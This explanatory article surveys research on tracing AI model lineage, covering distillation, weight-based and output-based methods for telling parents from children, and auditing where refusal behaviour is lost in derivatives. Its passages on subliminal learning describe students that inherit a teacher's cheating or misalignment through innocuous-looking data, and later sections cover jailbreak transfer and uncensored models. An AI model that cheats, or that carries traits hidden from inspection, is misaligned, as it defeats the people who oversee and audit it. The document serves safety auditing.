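The main test covered 56 models in seven groups of relatives, which gave 770 pairs. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that let through no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. The test counted any two members of a group as related, so it doesn't show whether Stemma can tell a parent from a sibling or a cousin.

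Stemma's advantage over earlier methods depends partly on how researchers format the prompts. The team also tested the token matching that Nikolić and colleagues use, though without the control models, and got an AUC of only 0.556. In many of these comparisons, one model received plain text and the other received the same text in a chat format. When every model received plain text, token matching scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still found more of the related pairs at the 1% threshold. A change of format seems to affect multiple-choice answers much less than a model's choice of first word.

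### Why distillation is hard to see

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs but copies none of its weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the link. A student often has a parent as well as a teacher, because developers usually start from an existing model rather than random weights. DeepSeek, for example, made several models by training Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Their weights descend from Qwen, and their outputs also resemble Qwen's, since Wu and colleagues found them near the Qwen3 models. Stemma's tests likewise place each distilled model with the student's base. One of these is a Mistral-7B distilled from a Qwen-based DeepSeek model, and Zhang and colleagues would have counted it as an error if Stemma had matched it with the Qwen models in the test.

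A student model's outputs can resemble the teacher's for several reasons. The developer may have distilled the teacher, the two companies may have used the same training data, as in PhyloLM's Common Crawl cluster, or both models may have become good at the same tasks. The student could also have learned from the teacher's answers by accident, because people post a lot of AI-written text on the web. Unusual shared mistakes would rule out convergence on correct answers, but the mistakes could still have a common source. The cleanest experiment would be to train a second copy of the student without the teacher's outputs and see whether the resemblance disappears, but only someone with the student's training data could do that.

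In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Outsiders can't check this by comparing weights, because the leading American models are closed, and the comparison wouldn't detect distillation anyway. They can't easily use Stemma either, because it needs the suspected source's token probabilities to choose its questions. Records of who sent which prompts to the American models would be better evidence, but the companies that run those models hold the records.

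### Traits that pass through numbers

A student may pick up more from its teacher than its developer intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which a teacher passes on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
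2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. They also gave a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions training one on the other's outputs moves its weights in the other's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

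*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation of the result. The link between a preference for cats and a preference for certain numbers is an accident of the teacher's weights, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can acquire the preference for cats from the numbers.

Later studies find that the effect is strongest between models with the same base, but differ on whether a shared base is necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect between different bases with far more data. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student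 did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition most thoroughly, using small models with known starting weights and training data. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points in those students. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points among them. The effect can therefore occur without a common base, but it is then usually tiny.

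Their results were different when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the closest comparisons a common base gave no consistent advantage. The student can learn the preference directly from these probabilities, because the teacher gives animal words a higher probability than usual even where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues hid the probabilities of animal names, transfer fell sharply.

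Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably transmits traits. In their experiments it appeared only at certain LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the background instructions. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a far smaller model, so both results may hold for the models tested.

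A preference for cats is harmless, but worse traits would matter for safety if they could pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) studied teachers and students with the same base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, a student trained only on a cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat at a computer chess game in 58% of attempts, compared with 11% before training.

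Filtering the data gives limited protection. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned, though less so than the teacher, even when another model had first removed the openly misaligned answers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student picked up a teacher's preference for dolphins from the teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts, and the effect was about as strong when the texts contradicted that preference. The paper suggests that tracking which model wrote the data, and testing that model directly, may work better than inspecting the data.

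### Whether distillation is descent

The manuscript comparison supports counting distillation as descent. Scholars say a copy of a manuscript descends from the original because its words came from there, even though the two share no ink or parchment. A stronger, practical argument is that a diagram without teachers would leave out one possible source of faults. People want to know a model's ancestry partly to find out where its faults came from, and the subliminal learning experiments show that some can come from a teacher.

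The first argument against counting distillation as descent is that it comes in degrees. A developer may train a student model on a million of a teacher's answers, or on ten that happened to be on a web page. If any amount counted, most recent models would descend from ChatGPT, and a diagram that included all those links would be useless for tracing lineage. Any minimum amount would be arbitrary, and outsiders could rarely check whether a developer had exceeded it. Copying weights is much easier to define, and it usually leaves evidence that anyone with both sets of weights can examine.

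The better solution is to use "descent" only for inherited weights and record teachers as a separate kind of link. Researchers needed something similar for the dog tumours, because the tumours' nuclear and mitochondrial DNA had different histories. In a diagram, one of DeepSeek's distilled models would have a solid line from Qwen, the source of its weights, and a dotted line from R1, its teacher. The solid lines would also help to interpret the dotted ones, since hidden traits pass through generated text most strongly between models that share a base. If a student and its teacher share one, an auditor has more reason to test the student for the teacher's faults.

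## Direction of descent: telling parent from child

The distance between two models can show that they are closely related but not which came first, because it is the same in both directions. Suppose model B is 1 unit from both A and C, and A and C are 1.4 units apart. The natural way to connect them is A–B–C. But B could be A's child and C's parent, or C's child and A's parent, or the parent of both, and all three histories would produce the same distances.

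The three histories differ only in their root. If A is the root, B is its child and C its grandchild. If B is the root, A and C are both its children. In general, a correct tree of *n* models without arrows has *n* possible histories, one for each model that could be the root, so identifying the root settles the direction of every link.

### Where the root comes from

Researchers usually root a tumour's tree using the patient's healthy tissue. If healthy cells have a C at some position in the DNA and some tumour cells have a T, the T is the mutation, and the cells that carry it descend from a cell that had a C. Without the healthy sample, the C could equally be the mutation.

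A base model can serve the same purpose if its developer has documented it, as is usual for well-known families such as Llama. Upload dates are less reliable, because a developer may publish a parent after its child, and anyone can upload an old model again under a new name.

If nobody knows the root, researchers can choose one by convention. Wu and colleagues rooted their tree of model families at the midpoint, halfway along the longest path between two leaves. This root is correct if every line has changed at about the same rate since the common ancestor. Wu and colleagues believe that some of these families changed faster than others, so the midpoint may be the wrong place for the root.

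### Outlying weights

Horwitz and colleagues wanted to infer the direction of descent from the weights. Their method, MoTHer, relies on a quantity that steadily rises or falls during training. They tracked four candidates during fine-tuning (variance, skewness, entropy and kurtosis), and only kurtosis changed consistently in every model.

Kurtosis measures how far a set of numbers is affected by outliers, values far from the average. For the weights *w* in one layer, with an average of *μ*, it is

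*k* = average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ / (average of (*w* − *μ*)²)²

If a layer has eight weights, four of them −1 and four 1, their average is zero, both averages in the formula are 1, and the kurtosis is 1. If one of the −1s becomes −3 and one of the 1s becomes 3, the numerator rises to 21 and the denominator to 9, so the kurtosis is 2.33. MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of a model's layers to get a single score.

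Horwitz and colleagues found that this score rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs a wide range of weights for a large, varied dataset but a narrower range for a small, specialised one. This explanation is unproven, but the pattern was fairly regular. In a test of nine learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, the pattern failed only at the two where the model didn't learn its task properly. The score also became noisy once a model had stopped improving, so it may not reliably order two versions from late in the same training run.

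Since pretraining and fine-tuning have opposite effects on the score, the user has to tell MoTHer which kind of training each model had. Suppose one model scores 3.3 and a close relative scores 3.1. The first is the parent if the training between them was fine-tuning, and the second is the parent if it was pretraining.

### The cheapest directed tree

MoTHer combines the distances and the kurtosis scores as follows:

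1. Sort the models into families by the distances between their weights. The user supplies the number of families.
2. In each family, calculate the distance between every pair of models. If all of them are LoRA models, use the rank of the difference between their weights instead.
3. Give every possible parent and child a cost, which is their distance plus a penalty if their kurtosis scores point the wrong way.
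4. Find the tree with the lowest total cost.

The cost of making model *i* the parent of model *j* is

*M*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢⱼ + *λ*(*K*ᵢⱼ XOR *T*ᵢⱼ)

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance, *K*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* has a lower kurtosis than *j* and 0 otherwise, and *T*ᵢⱼ is 1 for pretraining and 0 for fine-tuning. XOR is 1 only if *K* and *T* differ, so the penalty *λ* applies to a fine-tuned model if its supposed parent has the lower kurtosis. Horwitz and colleagues set *λ* to 0.3 times the average distance, and other values made almost no difference to their results.

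Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example have kurtosis scores of 3.3, 3.2 and 3.1, and fine-tuning produced all the differences between them. The penalty is then about 0.23, and the costs are:

| Parent | Cost with A as child | Cost with B as child | Cost with C as child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| B | 1.23 | – | 1.00 |
| C | 1.63 | 1.23 | – |

Choosing the best-scoring parent for each model separately can make A and B each other's parent, which is impossible. MoTHer therefore uses an algorithm that Yoeng-Jin Chu and Tseng-Hong Liu published in 1965 and Jack Edmonds published in 1967. It starts with the best-scoring parent for each model and looks for loops. It treats each loop as a single point, finds the best-scoring tree for the simplified set, then reopens the loop and removes the link that the tree can best do without.

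In the example, removing the link from B to A leaves A as the root, B as its child and C as its grandchild, at a total cost of 2.00. The total would be 2.23 with B as the root and A and C as its children, and 2.46 for the chain that starts from C. The algorithm always finds the lowest-cost tree without trying every tree, which would be infeasible even for 21 models because they have about 3 × 10²⁶ possible rooted trees.

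If the user had said the differences came from pretraining, every penalty would have moved to the opposite direction. The best-scoring tree would then have been the chain from C to B to A, the reverse of the first answer, even though the weights were the same.

### How well MoTHer works

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on trees of 21 image models. Each tree had a pretrained model at the root, four children fine-tuned on different tasks, and four grandchildren from each child. They counted a link as correct only if MoTHer connected the right two models in the right direction.

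| Kind of fine-tuning | Correct links |
|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA with a single rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 83% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

The errors among the fully fine-tuned models came from two of the five trees, where the kurtosis gave the wrong direction. In a larger tree, with 121 models over five levels, MoTHer got 79% of the links right. In a separate set of fully fine-tuned trees, setting 90% of the weights to zero reduced its accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

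Stable Diffusion's model cards describe how versions 1.1 to 1.5 are related, which allowed a test on real models. MoTHer recovered three of the four links, but misleading distances led it to identify version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

To get this result, Horwitz and colleagues labelled the versions as products of general training, like pretraining, even though the developers made each later version by training an earlier one further. They chose this label because the later versions were better general-purpose models, which is sensible, but they already had the model cards. Someone with five undocumented models could just as reasonably have labelled them as fine-tuned, and MoTHer would then have favoured the opposite directions. The same doubt would arise with a language model trained further on hundreds of billions of words of code.

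### Siblings that are too similar

The siblings in these test trees had mostly learned different tasks. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by fine-tuning all their models on the same images. They started from ten pretrained models and gave MoTHer 12 descendants of each, so there were 120 true links to find.

In the easiest version, the 12 descendants were successive snapshots of one fine-tuning run. MoTHer found 98 of the 120 links, an F1 score of 0.82. It found 11 when the descendants differed in their random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. It found 10 when they differed in learning rate, 9 when they differed in the design of the final layer, and none when they differed in the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights.

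MoTHer's accuracy was nevertheless about 99% in every version, because Falk and colleagues calculated it over all possible links. There are almost 17,000 ways to choose a parent and a child from 130 models, and nearly all of them are wrong. A program that reported no links would have been 99.3% accurate, slightly better than MoTHer in every version except the snapshots.

The failure with different optimizers arises because they move models very different distances from their pretrained parent. SGD moved models an average of only 3 units, while AdamW moved them 448. If the changes were at right angles, an AdamW model would be 448 units from its parent and 448.01 from an SGD sibling. These distances would barely help distinguish the parent from the sibling, and the SGD model has probably changed too little for its kurtosis to help.

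The failure with different seeds is harder to explain. Horwitz and colleagues had tested three copies of a model that differed only in their seed, and MoTHer placed them correctly because they were further from one another than from their parent. The siblings in Falk and colleagues' collection may have been closer together, since they all learned the same task and may have changed in some of the same ways. If two children move equally far from their parent in directions less than 60° apart, they end up closer to each other than to the parent, and MoTHer will tend to link them.

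Batches of similar siblings are common because developers try many settings and upload several of the results. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 atlas paper that, in real repositories, the model with the nearest weights is not always a parent or child. They propose special rules for recurring patterns, such as exact duplicates, rounded copies, successive snapshots of one run, and groups of models from a search over settings.

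### The size of the weights

Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, propose that the parent should be the model whose weights have the smaller norm, regardless of the training stage. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In a simplified mathematical model of a very wide network, they show that training moves the weights steadily further from their starting point. When they trained and then fine-tuned eight small image networks, the norm rose throughout both stages.

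This can go wrong if the developer uses strong weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Yu and Wang argue that developers avoid decay strong enough to cause this problem, because it would harm the model's performance.

Yu and Wang tested the rule on 366 Stable Diffusion models and 95 Llama models from Hugging Face. The norm correctly identified the parent in 95–97% of parent-child pairs for three versions of Stable Diffusion and in 89% for Llama 2. For Llama 3 it was right in only 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Yu and Wang measured only some of the weights and chose those weights using a tenth of the models.

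They also trained a neural network to recognise parents and children from examples, and it did better than the norm alone. But it has to be trained on models whose relations are already known. The evidence that weights reveal direction is good for image models but much less settled for language models. Horwitz and colleagues' tests of MoTHer also used image models, so they don't resolve the question for language models.

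### TRACE: what a child keeps from its parent

The weights of closed models are unavailable, and comparisons of outputs, such as PhyloLM's, are as symmetric as distances between weights, so they can't show which model is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction from outputs. Fine-tuning a model on a set of questions and answers raises the probability it gives to those answers. A child starts with its parent's weights, so it should keep much of the parent's improvement and add its own. The parent lacks the child's improvement on examples that only the child has seen.

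The TRACE method gives a model a question together with the known answer and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. This requires an interface that returns probabilities, but not access to the weights.

For each task, TRACE averages the logarithms of these probabilities, first over the tokens in an answer and then over 100 examples. The deviation from model *f* to model *m* is *m*'s average minus *f*'s. A deviation of 0.4 means that *m* typically gives each correct token about 1.5 times the probability that *f* does. Unlike a distance, which is the same in both directions, the deviation changes sign to −0.4 when the two models are swapped.

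Between a true parent and its child, only one task should show a deviation, the one on which the developer trained the child. With an earlier ancestor, two or more tasks should show positive deviations. With a descendant, at least one should be negative, because the descendant has learned something that *m* hasn't. The version called TRACE-Edge turns this into a score for each candidate parent:

score = largest deviation − the greater of (second-largest deviation, size of the most negative deviation)

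Suppose a developer trained a model on summarising and then trained the result on translation to make *m*. The scores of four candidates might be:

| Candidate parent of *m* | Translation | Summarising | Mathematics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Grandparent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Child of *m*, trained on mathematics | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sibling of *m*, trained on mathematics | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

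TRACE-Edge calculates this score for every ordered pair of models. The user has to identify the root, and the method allows it no parent. TRACE-Edge then uses the same algorithm as MoTHer, but to find the tree with the highest total score.

The score works less well if some tasks leave much larger traces than others. If training the parent had produced a deviation of 1.0 on summarising, the parent would still score 0.4, but the grandparent would score 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and win. This happens whenever the parent's training left a trace more than twice as large as the child's. Ogawa and colleagues found that one task, mathematical word problems, left a far larger trace than the rest. In four of their five designs for test trees, one of the root's two children had learned that task, so this weakness may account for some of TRACE-Edge's errors.

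The alternative version, TRACE-Set, is less sensitive to the size of the traces. For each model, it lists the tasks on which the model beats the root by more than a fixed threshold. A parent's list should be its child's list with one task missing. If *m*'s list is summarising and translation, its parent could be a model whose list is summarising alone. But the lists don't record the order of training, so a model that learned translation first and summarising second would have the same list as *m*.

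### The test on 25 trees

Ogawa and colleagues built five trees for each of five designs. Most trees had seven models (a root, two children and four grandchildren), and one design had two more at a fourth level. The roots were small Llama and Qwen base models, and all fine-tuning in the main test used LoRA.

They compared TRACE with two simpler approaches. One, adapted from Nikolić and colleagues' provenance test, links the models whose next-token predictions agree most often and then directs the links away from the known root. The other treats every model as a direct child of the root. They ran the comparison once with examples used in fine-tuning and once with examples from the same datasets that were held out of training.

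| Method | Correct parents, training examples | Correct parents, held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| Output similarity | 62% | 51% |
| Every model descends from the root | 32% | 32% |

With the training examples, both versions of TRACE clearly beat output similarity. With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge's lead is small compared with the variation in results between trees. For trees rooted at Llama-3.1-8B, it identified only 23% of the parents, fewer than guessing that the root is every model's parent would have.

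In these experiments, child models kept their ancestors' familiarity with particular training examples much better than any general skill at the task. In 22 of 24 cases, models tested with training examples showed the expected improvement on tasks their ancestors had learned. With held-out examples, they did so in 11 of 24, about what chance would give.

TRACE is therefore most useful to someone who has the training data. Ogawa and colleagues give the example of a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the contractor started from the agreed model. An outsider might also have the data if the developer used a public dataset and named it. Even with held-out examples, the user needs to know which tasks the developers trained the models on.

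TRACE can also estimate the root. Fine-tuning improves a model on one task and may harm it on others, so the model whose fit varies least between tasks is probably the root. This rule picked the right model in 22 of the 25 trees with training examples and in 15 with held-out ones. Using the estimated root instead of the true one reduced TRACE-Edge's accuracy from 74% to 71% with training examples, and from 56% to about 48% with held-out ones. With held-out examples, the estimate was wrong for all the deeper trees and for every tree in which all the models had learned to summarise.

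Direction may be easier to determine for models with open weights. Ogawa and colleagues also built trees from the distances between weights, and these contained every true link in all 25 trees. Once the root is known, the direction of each link follows. A separate sign of direction may therefore be unnecessary when someone can download the weights and knows the base model, at least for small collections with no missing models and with siblings that learned different tasks.

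### Missing ancestors

MoTHer and TRACE both choose each model's parent from the models in the collection, and neither can add a missing one. The true parent may well be absent from a public repository. Its developer may have deleted it, or may have trained a model in several stages and published only the last. Both methods also assume that each model has a single parent, which excludes merges.

If the parent is missing, a grandparent can look like the parent. In the TRACE example, removing the parent leaves the grandparent and the sibling tied with a score of 0.1, so measurement noise would determine which one ranks first. Distances can produce the same tie. If the missing parent was 1 unit from the grandparent and from each of two children, and all the changes were at right angles, each child is 1.41 units from both the grandparent and its sibling.

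The distances may still contain a clue that a model is missing. If the two children had really descended from the grandparent separately, moving 1.41 units each, they would be 2 units apart. They are closer than that because they share the missing parent's changes. With changes at right angles, the squared length of the shared part is

(squared distance from grandparent to first child + squared distance from grandparent to second child − squared distance between the children) / 2

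In this case it is (2 + 2 − 2) / 2 = 1, which puts the missing parent 1 unit from the grandparent. Neighbour joining uses the same calculation to place ancestors, here applied to squared distances. The calculation needs at least two surviving children, because a single child of a missing parent looks the same as a model fine-tuned for longer. The result is only a hint, because two separate children of the grandparent would also be unusually close if their developers had trained them on similar data.

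Clonal trees of tumours can include both extinct and surviving ancestors. Neighbour joining can add missing ancestors to a tree of models, but it can't place an existing model as the ancestor of another. MoTHer and TRACE can do that, but they can't add missing ancestors. A method for real model collections would need to handle both kinds of ancestor.

People can also exploit the difference between a parent and a grandparent. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries to claim credit for a model by presenting its grandparent as their own work and as its parent. A test of relatedness would support the claim, because the two models are related. They also consider a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model over several generations to hide its origin.

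To check a claimed parent, Shang and colleagues construct a third model. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent had before its own training. This third model should represent what the child forgot or changed. They then convert the three models' responses to test inputs into lists of numbers and check whether the child's list and the third model's list add up to the parent's.

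They describe this agreement as a necessary condition for parentage, so failing the test counts against the claim, but passing doesn't prove it. The weights of any two models of the same shape would add up in this way, whether or not the models are related, so all the evidence has to come from the responses. The test also requires the parent's starting weights, which an outsider may not have.

When a collection may be incomplete, calling a model an ancestor is safer than calling it a parent. Yu and Wang report that their methods can detect descent across more than one generation, and a finding of descent would still be true if someone later discovered a missing model between the two models.

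## Placing the loss of a safety property on a branch

An auditor with a lineage tree can test the models in it and look for the branch where a safety property disappeared. Suppose the property is refusing harmful requests, and the auditor counts a model as safe if it refuses at least 90% of a fixed set of them. A derivative that fails this test can have one of three histories:

- Its parent had already lost the property, and the derivative inherited the loss.
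- Its parent was safe, and the derivative lost the property on its own branch.
- It descends from a base model that never learned to refuse, so there was nothing to lose.

The right response depends on why the derivative lacks the property. If it inherited the loss, the auditor should test every other descendant of the same ancestor. If the loss first occurred in the derivative, the cause is probably something its developer did, and its siblings may be fine. If it came from a base model that never had the property, the developer left out a stage of training.

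A pass mark can also make a gradual loss look sudden. If four successive generations refuse 98%, 94%, 91% and 88% of the requests, a 90% pass mark places the loss on the last branch, even though refusals fell by at least as much on each earlier branch. Auditors should therefore record each model's score as well as whether it passed.

### Losses that never happened

People usually compare a derivative with the instruct model, so a derivative made from the base model can look as if it has lost its safety training. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested seven public derivatives of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B models, as well as the base model. Meta's instruct model scored 55.8 on their safety scale of 0 to 100, which averages results on five collections of harmful prompts. They also measured how far each model's weights were from the instruct model's in one middle-layer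 matrix.

| Model | Difference in weights from the instruct model | Safety score relative to the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC | 0.9% | −1.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 1.3% | −5.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | 2.4% | +6.2 |
| Abliterated | 3.4% | −1.9 |
| CyberXP Agent | 3.8% | −2.0 |
| code-instruct | 18.3% | −3.1 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 18.3% | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (the base model) | 18.3% | −17.5 |

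Aegis and code-instruct are as far from the instruct model as the base model is, while the other five derivatives are much closer. Aegis and code-instruct probably descend from the base model, since light fine-tuning would have barely changed its distance from the instruct model. If they descended from the instruct model instead, it would be a coincidence that both ended up at exactly that distance. Comparing their weights with the base model's would settle the question.

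If this is right, Aegis has not lost any safety. It scores 14.2 points below the instruct model but 3.3 points above its probable parent, which makes sense because its developer trained it on a content-safety dataset. Code-instruct scores 14.4 points above its probable parent. An auditor who assumed the wrong parent would record both improvements as losses.

### One loss or two

Suppose the root of a tree is safe, nobody has tested its child X, and both of X's children are unsafe. The loss happened either once, on the branch leading to X, or twice, on the two branches leading away from X. Assume each branch loses the property with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that no branch regains it, as the Dollo model assumes for mutations.

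The probability of a loss on the branch to X is 0.1, and both children are then certain to inherit the loss. The probability of two separate losses is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, because X has to keep the property and each child has to lose it. Given that both children lack the property, the probability of a single loss is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = 0.92, and the probability of two is 0.08.

If each branch loses the property with a probability of 0.5, the figures are 0.80 and 0.20. For any probability *p*, the chance that there was only one loss is

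1 / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*))

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so the result never falls below 0.80. If the assumptions hold, one loss is at least four times as likely as two, and an auditor can conclude this without knowing *p*.

These assumptions often fail because people do different things to models, so the chance of losing the property varies between branches. Suppose X is a rounded copy of the root, with a 0.01 probability of losing the property. The developers of both its children advertise them as uncensored, which makes a loss 90% likely on each of those branches. The probability of one loss at X is 0.01, and the probability of two separate losses is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.80. Two losses are now about 80 times as likely as one, although the tree and the test results are the same as before.

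The placement also depends on whether a branch can regain the property. If X has a third child, which is safe, and lost safety never returns, then X must have been safe and the two unsafe children must have lost the property separately. But if a child of an unsafe parent has a 0.1 probability of becoming safe again, a loss at X followed by one recovery is as likely as two separate losses. The first history has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081, and the second, in which the third child stays safe, has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081.

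Recoveries do happen, since any developer can add safety training to an unsafe model. Han and Takahashi offer a correction that developers can add to the weights of any Llama-3.2-1B derivative without further training. It raised the average safety score of the eight models in the table by 8.5 points.

### Testing the ancestor

The simplest way to decide between one loss and two is to test X. If X is safe, its children lost the property separately. If X is unsafe, the loss happened before they branched off. Testing X is often possible because many ancestral models are still online. Even if the developer has deleted X, someone may have published a compressed copy, which is a good substitute as long as the compression has not changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

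However, the test has to be reliable. In the original example, the probability that X is unsafe is 0.92 before the test. If a test that is wrong 10% of the time indicates that X is safe, that probability falls only to 0.55, so a single loss is still slightly more likely than two. A second test with the same result would lower it to 0.12, provided the two tests' errors were independent.

Errors of this size are realistic. Han and Takahashi had three language models judge every answer and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 answers. In some cases, using a single judge would have reversed the apparent effect of their correction on safety. They advise treating the sizes of the differences they report as rough indications. A difference of one or two points, like those for APIGen-FC and CyberXP Agent, is therefore poor evidence of a loss.

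Abliterated scored only 1.9 points below the instruct model, which is puzzling because its maker set out to remove its refusals. The instruct model itself scored 55.8, which left less room for a drop than one might expect with a safety-trained model. The researchers also gave every model background instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may have affected some models more than others. An auditor should therefore test parent and child under the same conditions rather than compare scores published by different developers.

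### Projecting risks from ancestor to descendant

Testing every model in a large tree takes a lot of work, so it would help if a result for one model held for its relatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the tree they built from models' answers to infer a model's risks from those known in its ancestors. They expect hidden backdoors, weaknesses to manipulative prompts and deceptive behaviour to pass down a lineage. If a parent turned out to be unsafe, auditors would check its descendants first instead of testing every new model from scratch.

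Wu and colleagues base this suggestion on their finding that fine-tuned models generally behave like their parents, but they did not measure safety. The suggestion also combines using ancestry to decide which models to test first with letting an ancestor's result replace some of the testing. The second use needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would leave an unsafe model unexamined.

The best evidence that related models share weaknesses comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The team started with 75 base models of about a billion weights each, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced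 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the failure rates matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for chance variation in the answers. For the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times out of ten, they also checked how often the other model did the same.

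| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Prompts with at least 90% failures in one model that also reach 90% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A shared base model matters much more than shared training text. Chang and colleagues also trained one base model twice more from the same starting weights, with the text in the same order. Tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic made the runs diverge, and models from different runs correlated at only 0.844. The weaknesses evidently come with the finished weights, and repeating the training does not reproduce them. This supports the decision to define descent by inherited weights.

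The pattern seems robust, since it also appeared in smaller models and when the team used different safety data. Their automatic judge often missed refusals, but the difference between related and unrelated models remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand.

Even so, the study doesn't show that a loss of safety passes from parent to child. All 150 models had received the same safety training, and the two models with a shared base were siblings. They had inherited weak spots in the base model that the safety training didn't cover. A correlation also doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. If one model failed on every prompt half as often as its sibling, their failure rates would correlate perfectly. Differences between base models trained on the same text accounted for 32% of the variation in overall failure rates, while the order of the safety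 examples accounted for 19%.

The results are still useful to auditors. When a prompt defeats one derivative of a base model, it makes sense to try it on the others. But siblings that share the same weak spots may fail at different rates, so each still needs to be tested separately.

### How much safety derivatives keep

In their audit of public derivatives, Han and Takahashi report that safety in the Llama group fell by an average of 4.9 points relative to the instruct model. This average includes the base model, which is not a derivative and scored lowest. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. Also excluding Aegis and code-instruct, which probably descend from the base model, reduces the drop to 0.9. Most of the apparent loss in this group therefore comes from models that probably never had Meta's safety training.

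On average, the four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, a small instruct model from Alibaba, scored 0.7 points higher than the original, but two of them changed much more. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, scored 13.5 points lower, and a model trained to call software functions scored 18.5 points higher. The function-calling model also refused far more harmless requests than the original did, so at least part of its gain came from refusing more requests in general.

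An auditor who assigned each instruct model's safety score to its descendants would have been within about six points for the five Llama models with similar weights, but wrong by more than 13 points for two of the four Qwen models. The auditor could not have predicted these larger errors from closeness in the tree. The function-calling model's weights differed from the instruct model's by only 0.1%, the smallest difference of the four, yet its safety score had changed the most.

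Other shortcuts are no more reliable. Aegis had the lowest score of the seven Llama derivatives, although its model card mentions safety. The refusal direction, which Xu and Sheng used as a fingerprint, had barely changed in Sushi-Coder, with a cosine of 0.97 to the instruct model's direction.

These figures don't measure how common losses are on Hugging Face, because Han and Takahashi chose the models for variety. They began with 2,688 derivatives of four small models and used keywords and a language model to find those with informative documentation. They then picked a mixture by hand, including models whose developers had deliberately trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals. A random sample would probably contain fewer deliberately unsafe models but more poorly documented ones, whose safety is harder to guess.

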